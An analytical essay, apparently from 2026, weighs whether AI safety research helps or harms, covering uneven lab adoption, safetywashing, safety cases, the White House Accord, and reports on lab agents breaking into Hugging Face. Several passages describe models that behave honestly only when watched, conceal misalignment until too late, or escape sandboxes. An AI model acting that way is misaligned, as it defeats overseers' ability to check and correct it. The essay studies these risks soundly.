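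If these are all true, strong research without strong policy puts cautious labs further behind. Investors then move their money to the reckless labs, which also use their better models to speed up their own research. The post predicts that the leading lab would end up more reckless than if safety research were weak. With weak research, cautious labs would still run some checks of their own, but they would stay close enough to take the lead with a lucky breakthrough. The best outcome combines strong research with strong policy, so that every lab has to meet the same standards. The post therefore calls for more advocacy funding, ideally without cuts to research.

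*Have we already lost*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, offers some support for the premise about adoption. Anthropic pioneered company policies that tie a model's deployment to its dangerous capabilities. According to the post, many of the policies other labs wrote afterwards were much less strict, many never mention ending a deployment, and xAI had plausibly already violated its own. Written policies are only a rough guide to practice, though, and the post also mentions that Anthropic has since revised its policy.

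The author calls the premise that cautious labs are slower "perhaps the weakest", but still leans toward accepting it. Safety tests use computing power, and a failed test can mean weeks of tracing the fault and retraining the model. A cautious lab may also turn down profitable contracts. The author's example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which led to a designation that stops federal contractors from using Anthropic's products. Krueger gives another reason to expect cautious labs to be slower. People take weeks to discuss results and make decisions, while an AI could take milliseconds, so a lab that keeps people in charge of its research may fall far behind one that doesn't.

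Anthropic's recent success counts against this premise. The post treats it as one of the more cautious labs, yet investors rushed to buy its shares when it went public. It might have grown even faster with fewer safeguards. The post also says that the top labs have had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety.

Its author lists several other ways the argument could fail. Businesses may prefer a safer supplier, and a reckless lab may have an accident that delays it longer than the tests would have. Safety work may become cheap enough that careful labs barely slow down. The low cost of the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested makes this more plausible for faults that a benchmark can measure. Even the worst labs may adopt some of the research, which would make them safer. A later section discusses how much of that gain rivals would then lose by racing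 harder.

The uneven-adoption argument is also a problem for Dai. If he makes an illegible problem legible, cautious labs may wait for a solution while reckless ones carry on, which is the concern raised in the EA Forum post. Dai wants policymakers as well as company leaders to understand these problems, and a government could make every lab wait. But if governments don't act, making problems legible could weaken the labs that respond.

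### The complaint that good work gets the blame

Wentworth is suspicious of the general form of Dai's reasoning, which is that a researcher shouldn't make something safer if other people will respond badly. He says the standard reply is "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to work on the bad response instead, though he doesn't necessarily endorse either.

Christiano makes a similar complaint about attempts to delay AI by keeping it less useful. He compares them to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. This might work for someone who only wants lower taxes, but it makes the taxes that remain more harmful than they need to be.

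Dai answers that the same defence would excuse capabilities research. People who make AI more capable can also say that a safe and highly capable AI would be good, and that they trust others to handle the safety. Wentworth sees a difference, because capabilities researchers directly build something dangerous, whatever other people do. Dai replies that a more capable system also does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it, and that a theoretical advance in capabilities isn't a dangerous object.

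Dai is right that researchers should consider how others will predictably use their work. Critch (2024) agrees, arguing in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field, including AI safety, is sure to help regardless of how people apply it. But the comparison with capability research doesn't show that safety work is harmful on balance. A working safeguard reduces the harm from a model that a lab would have released anyway. An advance that only makes the model more powerful usually has no such benefit to weigh against an earlier release.

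### The conflict with the "anyway" premise

Dai's argument and the "anyway" premise can't both be fully true of the same decision. If a lab would have released a model on 1 June whatever researchers did, solving a safety problem in March didn't bring the release forward. If the solution did bring it forward, the lab had been waiting for it and so was paying attention to safety research.

Supporters who argue that safety research can't hasten a release because labs never wait must also accept that a bad test result can't persuade a lab to delay one. The research would then have to help by making the deployed model less harmful or by giving a government grounds to intervene. Dai's own recommendation to make problems legible would also lose much of its value, since a legible problem holds a system back only if leaders wait for a solution.

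The two claims can be true of different decisions. A lab might delay a model's release until it has restricted the cyber functions, for example, but not delay it to fix a known tendency to flatter users.

The argument about useful products is easier to reconcile with labs that are indifferent to safety. A company that ignores every safety warning still has a reason to release a model sooner if RLHF makes the model follow instructions better. This conflicts with only one part of the "anyway" premise, that labs would deploy the same way without the research. In the uneven-adoption argument, reckless labs deploy anyway and only the cautious ones have to respond.

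Many commenters on Dai's post disputed his first step, that leaders hold systems back while legible problems are unsolved. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20 percent chance that it had catastrophic unsolved safety problems. A third observed that software companies have rushed releases ever since they became able to fix faults with online updates. Others thought that people can fail to notice even obvious problems when they have an incentive not to see them.

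These examples are weaker evidence about future systems than they seem. As one reply pointed out, current models may not be dangerous enough to justify a halt. A leader who tolerates an offensive chatbot might still refuse to deploy something that could kill millions of people. A later section discusses whether labs do hold models back over serious findings.

Dai answered these doubts by narrowing the claim from "legible problems" to problems that are actually likely to delay deployment. This protects the argument, but it may then cover much less. One commenter discussed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on Anthropic's model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Carlsmith's move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor spec, so if Carlsmith stayed away, dangerous AI would arrive just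 as soon but with worse instructions.

Labs may also bring deployment forward by less time than the research saves. In the earlier example, extra researchers finished the legible work a year early, and the period of exposure to unsolved illegible problems grew from two years to three. If the lab instead releases the system only three months sooner, that period grows from 24 months to 27. A lab that waits so little for solutions would also probably have released the system with more legible problems unsolved if the extra research hadn't been done, so the research prevents more harm. Both changes favor doing the research, but it could still be a mistake if the illegible problems are so dangerous that three more months of exposure outweigh the gain.

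### Gradual and sudden failures

Whether safety research does more good than harm also depends on how AI systems fail. Suppose a system has ten serious faults. If each adds a tenth of the expected harm, fixing three cuts the harm by 30 percent, which might justify a somewhat earlier release. But if any one fault is enough to cause a catastrophe, fixing three may barely reduce the danger, even though the system will look safer and be easier to sell. Most of the benefit then comes from fixing the last few faults, and research that stops short of them may do more to bring the release forward than to prevent a catastrophe.

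Gradual failures also give people warning. If weaker models show small versions of the faults that will make stronger models dangerous, illegible problems will tend to become legible without much effort from people like Dai. The commenter who defended work on the model spec thinks the best time for safety research is just before AI becomes dangerously capable, when researchers can demonstrate the problems and test solutions. On that view, solving problems as they appear is a sensible plan.

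Sudden failures would make this plan much riskier. Suppose a training method stops models from lying whenever people can check, but fails once a model can tell that nobody is checking. Each generation would pass its tests and sell well, and the lab would become more confident until a model was capable enough to exploit this flaw. The EA Forum post considers whether accidents might slow reckless labs down, and similarly argues that an advanced misaligned system may conceal itself until it is too late to respond.

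Christiano argues that if researchers had avoided RLHF to keep AI less useful, people would have underestimated models' abilities for longer and then had to adjust more abruptly. He also expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he sees less value in delaying the early stages. This gives him a reason to accept some acceleration now, as long as the later stages are gradual enough for researchers to learn from them.

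Christiano regards it as an open question whether models will learn to behave well only until they can get away with something worse. He thinks existing arguments make this plausible but can't justify 90 percent confidence. Researchers could investigate by producing small, controlled examples of such failures in the laboratory, which Christiano lists among the research he is most excited about. This work should also appeal to Dai, since a demonstration can make an illegible problem legible. But a critic in the discussion of Christiano's post warned that building a realistic example may require researchers to advance the capabilities that make the failure dangerous.

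## The objection that safety research makes deployment look acceptable

Dai's argument is about leaders who hold a system back until researchers solve a problem, while a related objection is about people outside the lab. Regulators, voters, recruits and investors can't examine a frontier model themselves, so they judge it partly by the safety work they hear about. If that work reassures them more than it should, they will demand fewer limits, and the lab will find it easier to deploy.

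Safety research can make deployment look acceptable even if the lab ignores the findings. Suppose no test result could change a company's release date. If a senator asks before the release whether the model is dangerous, the company can still hand her a 200-page report on its tests, and she may drop a bill that would have stopped the release. The objection is therefore consistent with one part of the "anyway" premise, that labs ignore what researchers find, but it conflicts with the other part, that labs would deploy just the same without the research.

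### Perceived and actual safety

A model's *actual safety* depends on how likely it is to cause serious harm, and its *perceived safety* depends on how likely outsiders think such harm is. Critics of safety work inside labs argue that this work raises perceived safety more than actual safety.

Suppose a government blocks any model it believes has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A new model has a 1 in 500 chance, and officials know this, so they plan to block it. The lab's safety team then reduces the chance to 1 in 600, but publishes so much reassuring material that officials believe it is 1 in 2,000 and allow the release. The safety team has made the model about 17 percent less dangerous, but the public now faces a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

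The result depends on what officials would have done without the research. If they had never planned to block the model, the 17 percent is a gain. If the true chance was 1 in 5,000 and officials feared it was 1 in 500, reassuring them would correct a mistake. Research can also make a model look more dangerous, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra did.

The objection assumes that a published test leads to weaker demands for limits in roughly these steps:

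1. A lab or an outside evaluator publishes a result about one danger under certain conditions. For example, expert testers may report that a model gave them little help with new biological weapons.
2. People who repeat the result leave out the conditions, until all that remains is that the company tested its model for weapons risks.
3. Their audience concludes that someone competent is dealing with the problem.
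4. Legislators turn to other bills, recruits accept jobs at the lab, and investors stop asking about disasters.

The second step can happen without anyone lying. A hurried reader of the Claude Opus 5.5 announcement could easily think that METR had checked the biological findings, although METR's tests supported Anthropic on a different risk.

The last step is harder to establish, because someone who learns that a company is testing its chatbot for weapons skills may become more worried. Critics mostly argue from other industries. For instance, a survey by the marketing firm C.O.nxt found that "natural" and animal-welfare claims made more than half of consumers more inclined to buy a food product. But choosing food is different from deciding whether to support a law, and the critics don't offer a comparable study of AI.

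### The charge of safetywashing

*Safetywashing* means presenting work as a gain in safety when it mainly improves a company's capabilities or reputation. The word is modelled on *greenwashing*, which goes back to hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. Reusing towels does save water, but critics complained that the hotels got a green reputation for something that saved them money on laundry, while leaving more harmful practices alone. Similarly, a lab can be guilty of safetywashing even if the research it advertises is sound.

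A lab might favor the kind of safety research that suits its business, or publicise a safety team that has little power. It might also say "safety" when it means that a chatbot is polite and unbiased, while its audience is thinking of disasters. If customers and politicians accept this, the lab has less reason to do the expensive work. (Some researchers also use the word for benchmarks that mostly track general capability, which a later section discusses.)

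Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, applies the charge to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that looking serious about safety helps these companies lobby politicians, market their products and recruit idealistic people to work on capabilities. One of his examples is the attractive pictures that labs publish of a model's inner workings. Safetywashing is one of his four reasons for thinking that safety researchers do more harm than good at these labs. Another is that their techniques help the labs build products, which is close to the criticism of RLHF.

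Ellen extended the complaint to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that lists jobs at AI labs. A commenter suggested that when an organisation known for helping people do good recommends a lab, the lab gains some of that organisation's good reputation. 80,000 Hours replied that a job at a lab, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some of its readers. Its article on the subject urges people to take great care before joining an organisation that might do enormous harm. Ellen answered that many readers go straight from the job listing to the application and never see this warning.

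Another commenter applied the replacement argument to safetywashing. If a good researcher turns down the job, safetywashing "will still be done, just marginally less effectively", and the lab will have one fewer employee who worries about catastrophe and might persuade colleagues to worry too.

But the qualities that make a researcher hard to replace can also make her presence at a lab more reassuring to the public. A biologist known for her independence may design better tests than her replacement would, but people are more likely to believe a lab that employs her. The objection is much weaker for a junior engineer, who adds little to the lab's public image. Ellen argues that people shouldn't treat this as an individual decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the labs and explained why, many people would notice.

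In 2026, some critics in the AI safety community complained that labs set the terms on which others judge their safety. A lab usually decides what an outside evaluator may examine and may have a say in what the evaluator publishes. It also sets the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides whether its models have crossed them. The critics think commentators are too lenient about this, partly because they know and like people who work at the labs. They would give labs very little credit for essays, voluntary pledges and promises to do better, and would give credit mainly for steps that require a lab to give something up.

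OpenAI's treatment of Astra partly fits this description. The company defined the Critical level, ran the tests and decided which safeguards would be enough for release. But it also gave Astra the worst rating, which delayed the product and drew attention to its dangers. A company that only wanted to look safe would have had reasons to stop after the first test, which may have been contaminated.

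Harsher criticism could also backfire. A lab that publishes a detailed account of its failures gives critics more material than a lab that publishes nothing. If the more open lab then gets most of the blame, both will learn to disclose less.

### Safety cases in aviation

Engineers wrote safety cases long before AI labs adopted them, and one of the best-known failures was in military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

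The defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40 percent of its listed hazards open but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to check the work properly. A careful study would have found the danger, a very hot pipe close to places where fuel could collect.

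Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to discount evidence that it isn't. She thinks they should instead try to find out how the system could be unsafe.

The comparison with AI holds only if several conditions match. Whoever writes the safety case must want a particular answer before starting, as a lab with a planned release date may. The reviewers must lack the time, knowledge or independence to catch mistakes, which is plausible for an evaluator who gets a few days with a model. Someone with the power to stop deployment must also rely on the safety case, and must have been ready to use that power if the safety case hadn't existed.

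The last condition is doubtful even for the Nimrod. The Royal Air Force had flown the aircraft since 1969 and probably wouldn't have grounded the fleet just because it lacked a safety case. Haddon-Cave treats the document as a lost opportunity to find the fault, not as the reason the aircraft was flying. His review is strong evidence that careless safety work can leave people falsely confident, but weaker evidence that it causes deployments that would not otherwise have happened.

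Red-teamers and people who test for dangerous capabilities try to show that a model can do harm, which is close to what Leveson recommends. Her criticism applies more to arguments that a lab's safeguards are good enough for release, because the lab needs that conclusion.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes its four layers of controls and audits. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should oversee the results.

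The government doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that companies don't have to publish their audit results. The accord also doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

The accord's wording is also loose. A former negotiator of national security agreements notes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. Gan quotes a firmer line, in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability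 and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

Although the accord is a promise of safety work rather than a piece of research, it is a useful test of the objection. Audits that a company can keep private might reassure the public without letting outsiders check the company's claims. If the objection is right, the accord should have weakened the demand for binding rules.

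Some of that day's events fit this objection. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of review but didn't commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). When a reporter asked Trump why tech leaders should regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

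The Senate also declined that day to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill, and Senator Ted Cruz objected.

But the prospects for a law were already poor. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" (AP, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing*, 2026). On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). That same day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut".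 By the morning of the signing, talks between the parties had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Cruz's reasons were similar to those he and the administration had given for years. He thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. In Roll Call's account, he doesn't mention the accord. The accord gave opponents of regulation something to praise instead of a law, but there is no good evidence that it kept a law from passing.

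The objection accuses the labs of calming the public, but their behavior in September doesn't fit that neatly either. According to AP, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for more government oversight, and Trump led the opposition to them. The companies were warning the public while Trump reassured it. Their calls for oversight don't show that they wanted strict rules. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Senator Josh Hawley complained that executives also supported an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing the regulations.

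The accord may also prepare the way for binding rules. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Senator Thom Tillis saw the meeting as the start of a process that might lead to some form of certification. Some people in Washington had expected this progression since June, when Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), recorded fears that the system would become mandatory.

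De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticised the secrecy around the voluntary June framework, under which the government can get access to a model for up to 30 days before release. If officials find a serious fault and say nothing, outsiders may take the release as a sign that the model passed.

Demand for rules persisted after the accord. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of those voters were probably thinking more about data centers than about catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders who have promised to investigate AI companies. Senator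 Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Trump can still veto a bill, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Investigators may also be able to hold the companies to their promises. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) warns that firms that make public safety commitments could face congressional inquiries about them. A lab that promised an outside audit and never commissioned one would be in a weaker position in such an inquiry than a lab that had promised nothing.

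Even so, the accord could influence which rules Congress considers. Gan points out that a law based on the four layers would make the audits compulsory but leave each lab free to choose its speed. Legislators who pass such a law may feel they have dealt with the problem, which would make a common rule on the pace of development less likely. It is too early to know whether this will happen.

### The reports on the Hugging Face break-in

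Safety research can also embarrass a lab. In late August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, published independent reports on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If outside safety work mainly reassures people, these reports should have helped OpenAI move past the incident.

Instead, political pressure on the company grew. In early September, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. On 30 September, the day after the White House ceremony, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on "Rogue AI".

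According to Krishnan, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators at the hearing that companies often can't supervise their agents in detail and rely on other AI systems to monitor them. He asked companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well the safeguards work, and incidents in which agents behave in unwanted ways. Several senators supported him, and some described the break-in as a warning about the limits of self-regulation.

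The specific demands went further than more openness:

- Hawley proposed to make companies liable for harm from agents that they design recklessly, and to let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards.
- Warner's bill would have required labs to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.
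- Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

OpenAI also paused some of its training, which a later section covers. None of the three demands had become law by the end of November. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

It is hard to say how much of this the reports caused. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed the break-in in July, so Congress would have known about it even if METR and Redwood had published nothing. AP describes Hawley's investigation as a response to the hacking itself, and other labs disclosed their own incidents that summer. Painter's testimony is the clearest link between the investigators and the political response, but senators might have reached the same view after hearing from OpenAI or Hugging Face instead.

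The reports show that outside researchers can work with labs and still publish something damaging. But the researchers studied a failure that was already public, so OpenAI would have had difficulty pretending that nothing had happened. Most safety research happens before a release, when the public knows only what the lab or its evaluators choose to disclose. If a private test found a fault, and a quiet fix and a reassuring summary followed, the public would get a very different impression. The Hugging Face case is therefore evidence against the claim that safety research always makes deployment look acceptable, but it tells us little about research done before release.

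### The reply that laws need measurements

Supporters of the research can also repeat that policy depends on it, since an audit law is of little use unless auditors know what to examine. On this view, research that seems to offer reassurance now will later be used to enforce such laws.

Illinois made this kind of checking a legal duty when it enacted its audit law in July 2026. The law came two months before the White House Accord, so the accord's voluntary audits didn't prevent it. In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* called the Illinois measure "relatively strong" and reported that Anthropic supported it. OpenAI was urging Congress to build on state measures, including this one. According to National Law Review, Illinois and other states will probably continue to set the standard companies must meet, because the new Congress is unlikely to override their laws.

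The labs may support an audit law because they sincerely want outsiders to check them, or because they prefer it to something stricter, such as a limit on their speed. A lab that already pays for audits also has a commercial reason to make its rivals do the same. The Illinois law shows that voluntary safety work and binding rules can coexist, but not that legislators acted because researchers had developed good tests. Legislators might have passed a similar law in response to public concern alone.

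Some laws also need less measurement than an audit law does. A company can report a break-in without estimating how dangerous its model is, and a victim can sue after the harm happens. But safety research can still help courts apply these laws. Under Hawley's proposal, a court might have to decide whether a company designed an agent recklessly or failed to build reasonable safeguards. It would probably ask what a careful developer would have tested and which protections were available at the time.

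If the labs' own practices are the only standard available, a company can defend weak tests by pointing out that its rivals use them too. A careless lab will struggle to make that defense if independent researchers have set a high standard.

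## The case for withholding research or attaching conditions to it

A researcher who accepts some of these objections can leave the lab, keep certain results unpublished, stop the research, or continue only if the company agrees to conditions.

### Resignation and refusal

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that the first post had 169 million views within five days.

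Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could improve itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. In his account, people at Anthropic understand the danger but expect no rival to act responsibly, so they feel they must build superintelligence first. He thought a private company shouldn't make that decision alone. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which carries the thread in Turkish, includes his remark to safety researchers that anyone trying to rush alignment should need extraordinary confidence that no better course is available.

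Coxon was mainly worried about the future. According to Mills (2026, *Scoop*), he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast a competitor, but he believed that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon had worked there for only four months, which limits what he could have seen. He gave up money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI.

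Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so the public lost no safety work when he left. When a safety researcher quits, the public loses her help in preventing whatever harm her work would have prevented. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two of Coxon's colleagues in safety who agreed with much of what he wrote and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

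Coxon ended by asking lab researchers whether they should keep working without protest because "it's happening anyway", or "call for different conditions". A researcher could call for different conditions by staying and bargaining as well as by resigning.

*The case for stopping AI safety research*, a LessWrong post from May 2024, argues that today's systems fail in obvious and manageable ways, and that fixing those failures will leave only the ones people can't understand or anticipate. It also argues that developers get much of this work free, from volunteers and small prize contests, and that the work speeds up capabilities.

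The first of these reasons resembles Dai's worry about hidden problems. But the people most likely to take the advice are those who already fear catastrophe. Labs would still pay employees to fix whatever embarrassed them or annoyed customers, because that work helps sell the product. If the worried researchers alone stopped, the remaining safety work would focus even more on obvious failures, the problem raised in the post.

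A less drastic option is to keep doing safety research but not publish results that mainly help a product. A researcher might publish a test that shows a model escaping from its sandbox but withhold a training method that makes it follow instructions better. This works best for someone outside the labs, since a lab employee's company already has the method. But other labs can't adopt an unpublished safeguard, and other researchers can't check it. Many results are also hard to classify. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found made models more truthful, which prevents some harm and also pleases customers.

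### Conditions and who can enforce them

A researcher who sets a condition has to decide what she will do if the lab refuses. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that her project would reduce expected harm by 6 units with no conditions, and by 10 if the lab also gave up the right to block publication. If she will walk away after a refusal, insisting is better only when the lab is more than 60 percent likely to agree. In general, let *a* be the gain without the condition, *b* the gain with it, and *q* the probability that the lab accepts. When *b* is positive, she should insist if

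*q* > *a* / *b*.

If the work would do harm without the condition, insisting on the condition is always better than working without it. A researcher who would do the work regardless loses nothing by asking, but a lab that knows this has little reason to agree. Researchers who are hard to replace, or who act together, can expect a better chance of agreement.

The main proposals differ in who could make a lab comply. The table gives their status at the start of December 2026.

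| Condition | What it would change | Status | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication without a lab veto | Unwelcome results would reach the public | Depends on each contract | The researcher, in court or by refusing more work |
| Funding independent of labs | An evaluator could criticise a lab without losing income | Some nonprofits have it | Funders |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders could check how a lab trains and guards its models | Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged it | The companies themselves |
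| A safety case before training goes on | A lab would have to justify continuing, as well as releasing | OpenAI's own requirement | OpenAI |
| Tools for pacing AI development | Governments would have a way to slow every lab | A request from lab employees | Nobody yet |
| Common standards and limits on pace | A careful lab wouldn't have to slow down alone | A proposal | Governments, if they pass laws or sign agreements |

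A right to publish doesn't remove all of a lab's influence. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in drew on transcripts that it analysed with OpenAI's permission, according to Hindustan Times. An evaluator that will need permission again has a reason to soften its criticism. Labs have more influence over their own employees. The American Bazaar reports that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI after telling colleagues that the company had become reluctant to publish research critical of AI. That is one departing employee's complaint, but a contractual right to publish would guard against what he described. Independent funding lets an evaluator keep operating after it loses a lab's goodwill, though it would still need access to models to test.

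Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators four days after Coxon resigned. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. The first of its three steps is to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* says these evaluators would report incidents, check that the company follows its stated safety practices, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. An evaluator who gets a few days with a finished model can't do most of this.

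According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic adopted this step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. No law stops either company from ending the access. In November, Amodei followed up with principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses some of them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

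Amodei's other two steps need more than one company. Frontier labs in democratic countries would agree to safety standards and to limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei concedes some agreements between competing labs would be legally difficult without government support. President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The charge has some basis, since Amodei also wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China.

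Lab employees had made a similar request two months earlier, in July 2026, when more than 1,100 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling on the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan later counted more than 1,300 signers. Some of them could slow their own company's work without waiting for a government, but they would then face the problem of slowing down alone, which a later section covers. The letter isn't legally binding. To make it a condition, the signers would have to say what they would stop doing if the government or their employers didn't respond.

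From September 2026, OpenAI requires a safety case before training continues, which applies an existing method at an earlier stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, so a lab could wait until a model was finished before making one. The models that broke into Hugging Face hadn't been released, so a check before release would have come too late.

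OpenAI both writes these safety cases and judges them. California's SB 53 provides some outside enforcement, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet that law, covers models the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally, so a promise about a model still in training may fall outside it. A $1 million fine would also be trivial for a company with revenue in the tens of billions.

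Amodei had proposed a stronger enforcer in June. The Decoder reports that he called for a government agency able to block or withdraw a model, and for compulsory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared this to aircraft inspection. Such an agency would spare researchers from bargaining for these terms one at a time, but Congress hasn't created one.

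### "It will happen anyway" as an excuse

Someone who works for a lab may also wonder whether she is doing wrong, even if refusing would change nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, needs work to support his family. A laboratory that develops such weapons offers him a job. If he refuses, it will hire a man who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. Judged by results alone, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning made the answer too easy, because it gives no special weight to the fact that George himself would be doing work he opposes.

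Amodei makes a related argument about companies in a passage quoted by Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, writing that not building AI forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that when several actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. This amounts to claiming that Anthropic builds AI better than its replacement would. That is a stronger defence than "it will happen anyway" because it could be false, and evidence about Anthropic's conduct bears on it.

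Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the next raid, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover argues that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and calls this the principle of divisibility. By this principle, if thousands of small contributions together make a frontier model dangerous, an engineer can't excuse one of them by pointing out how small it is.

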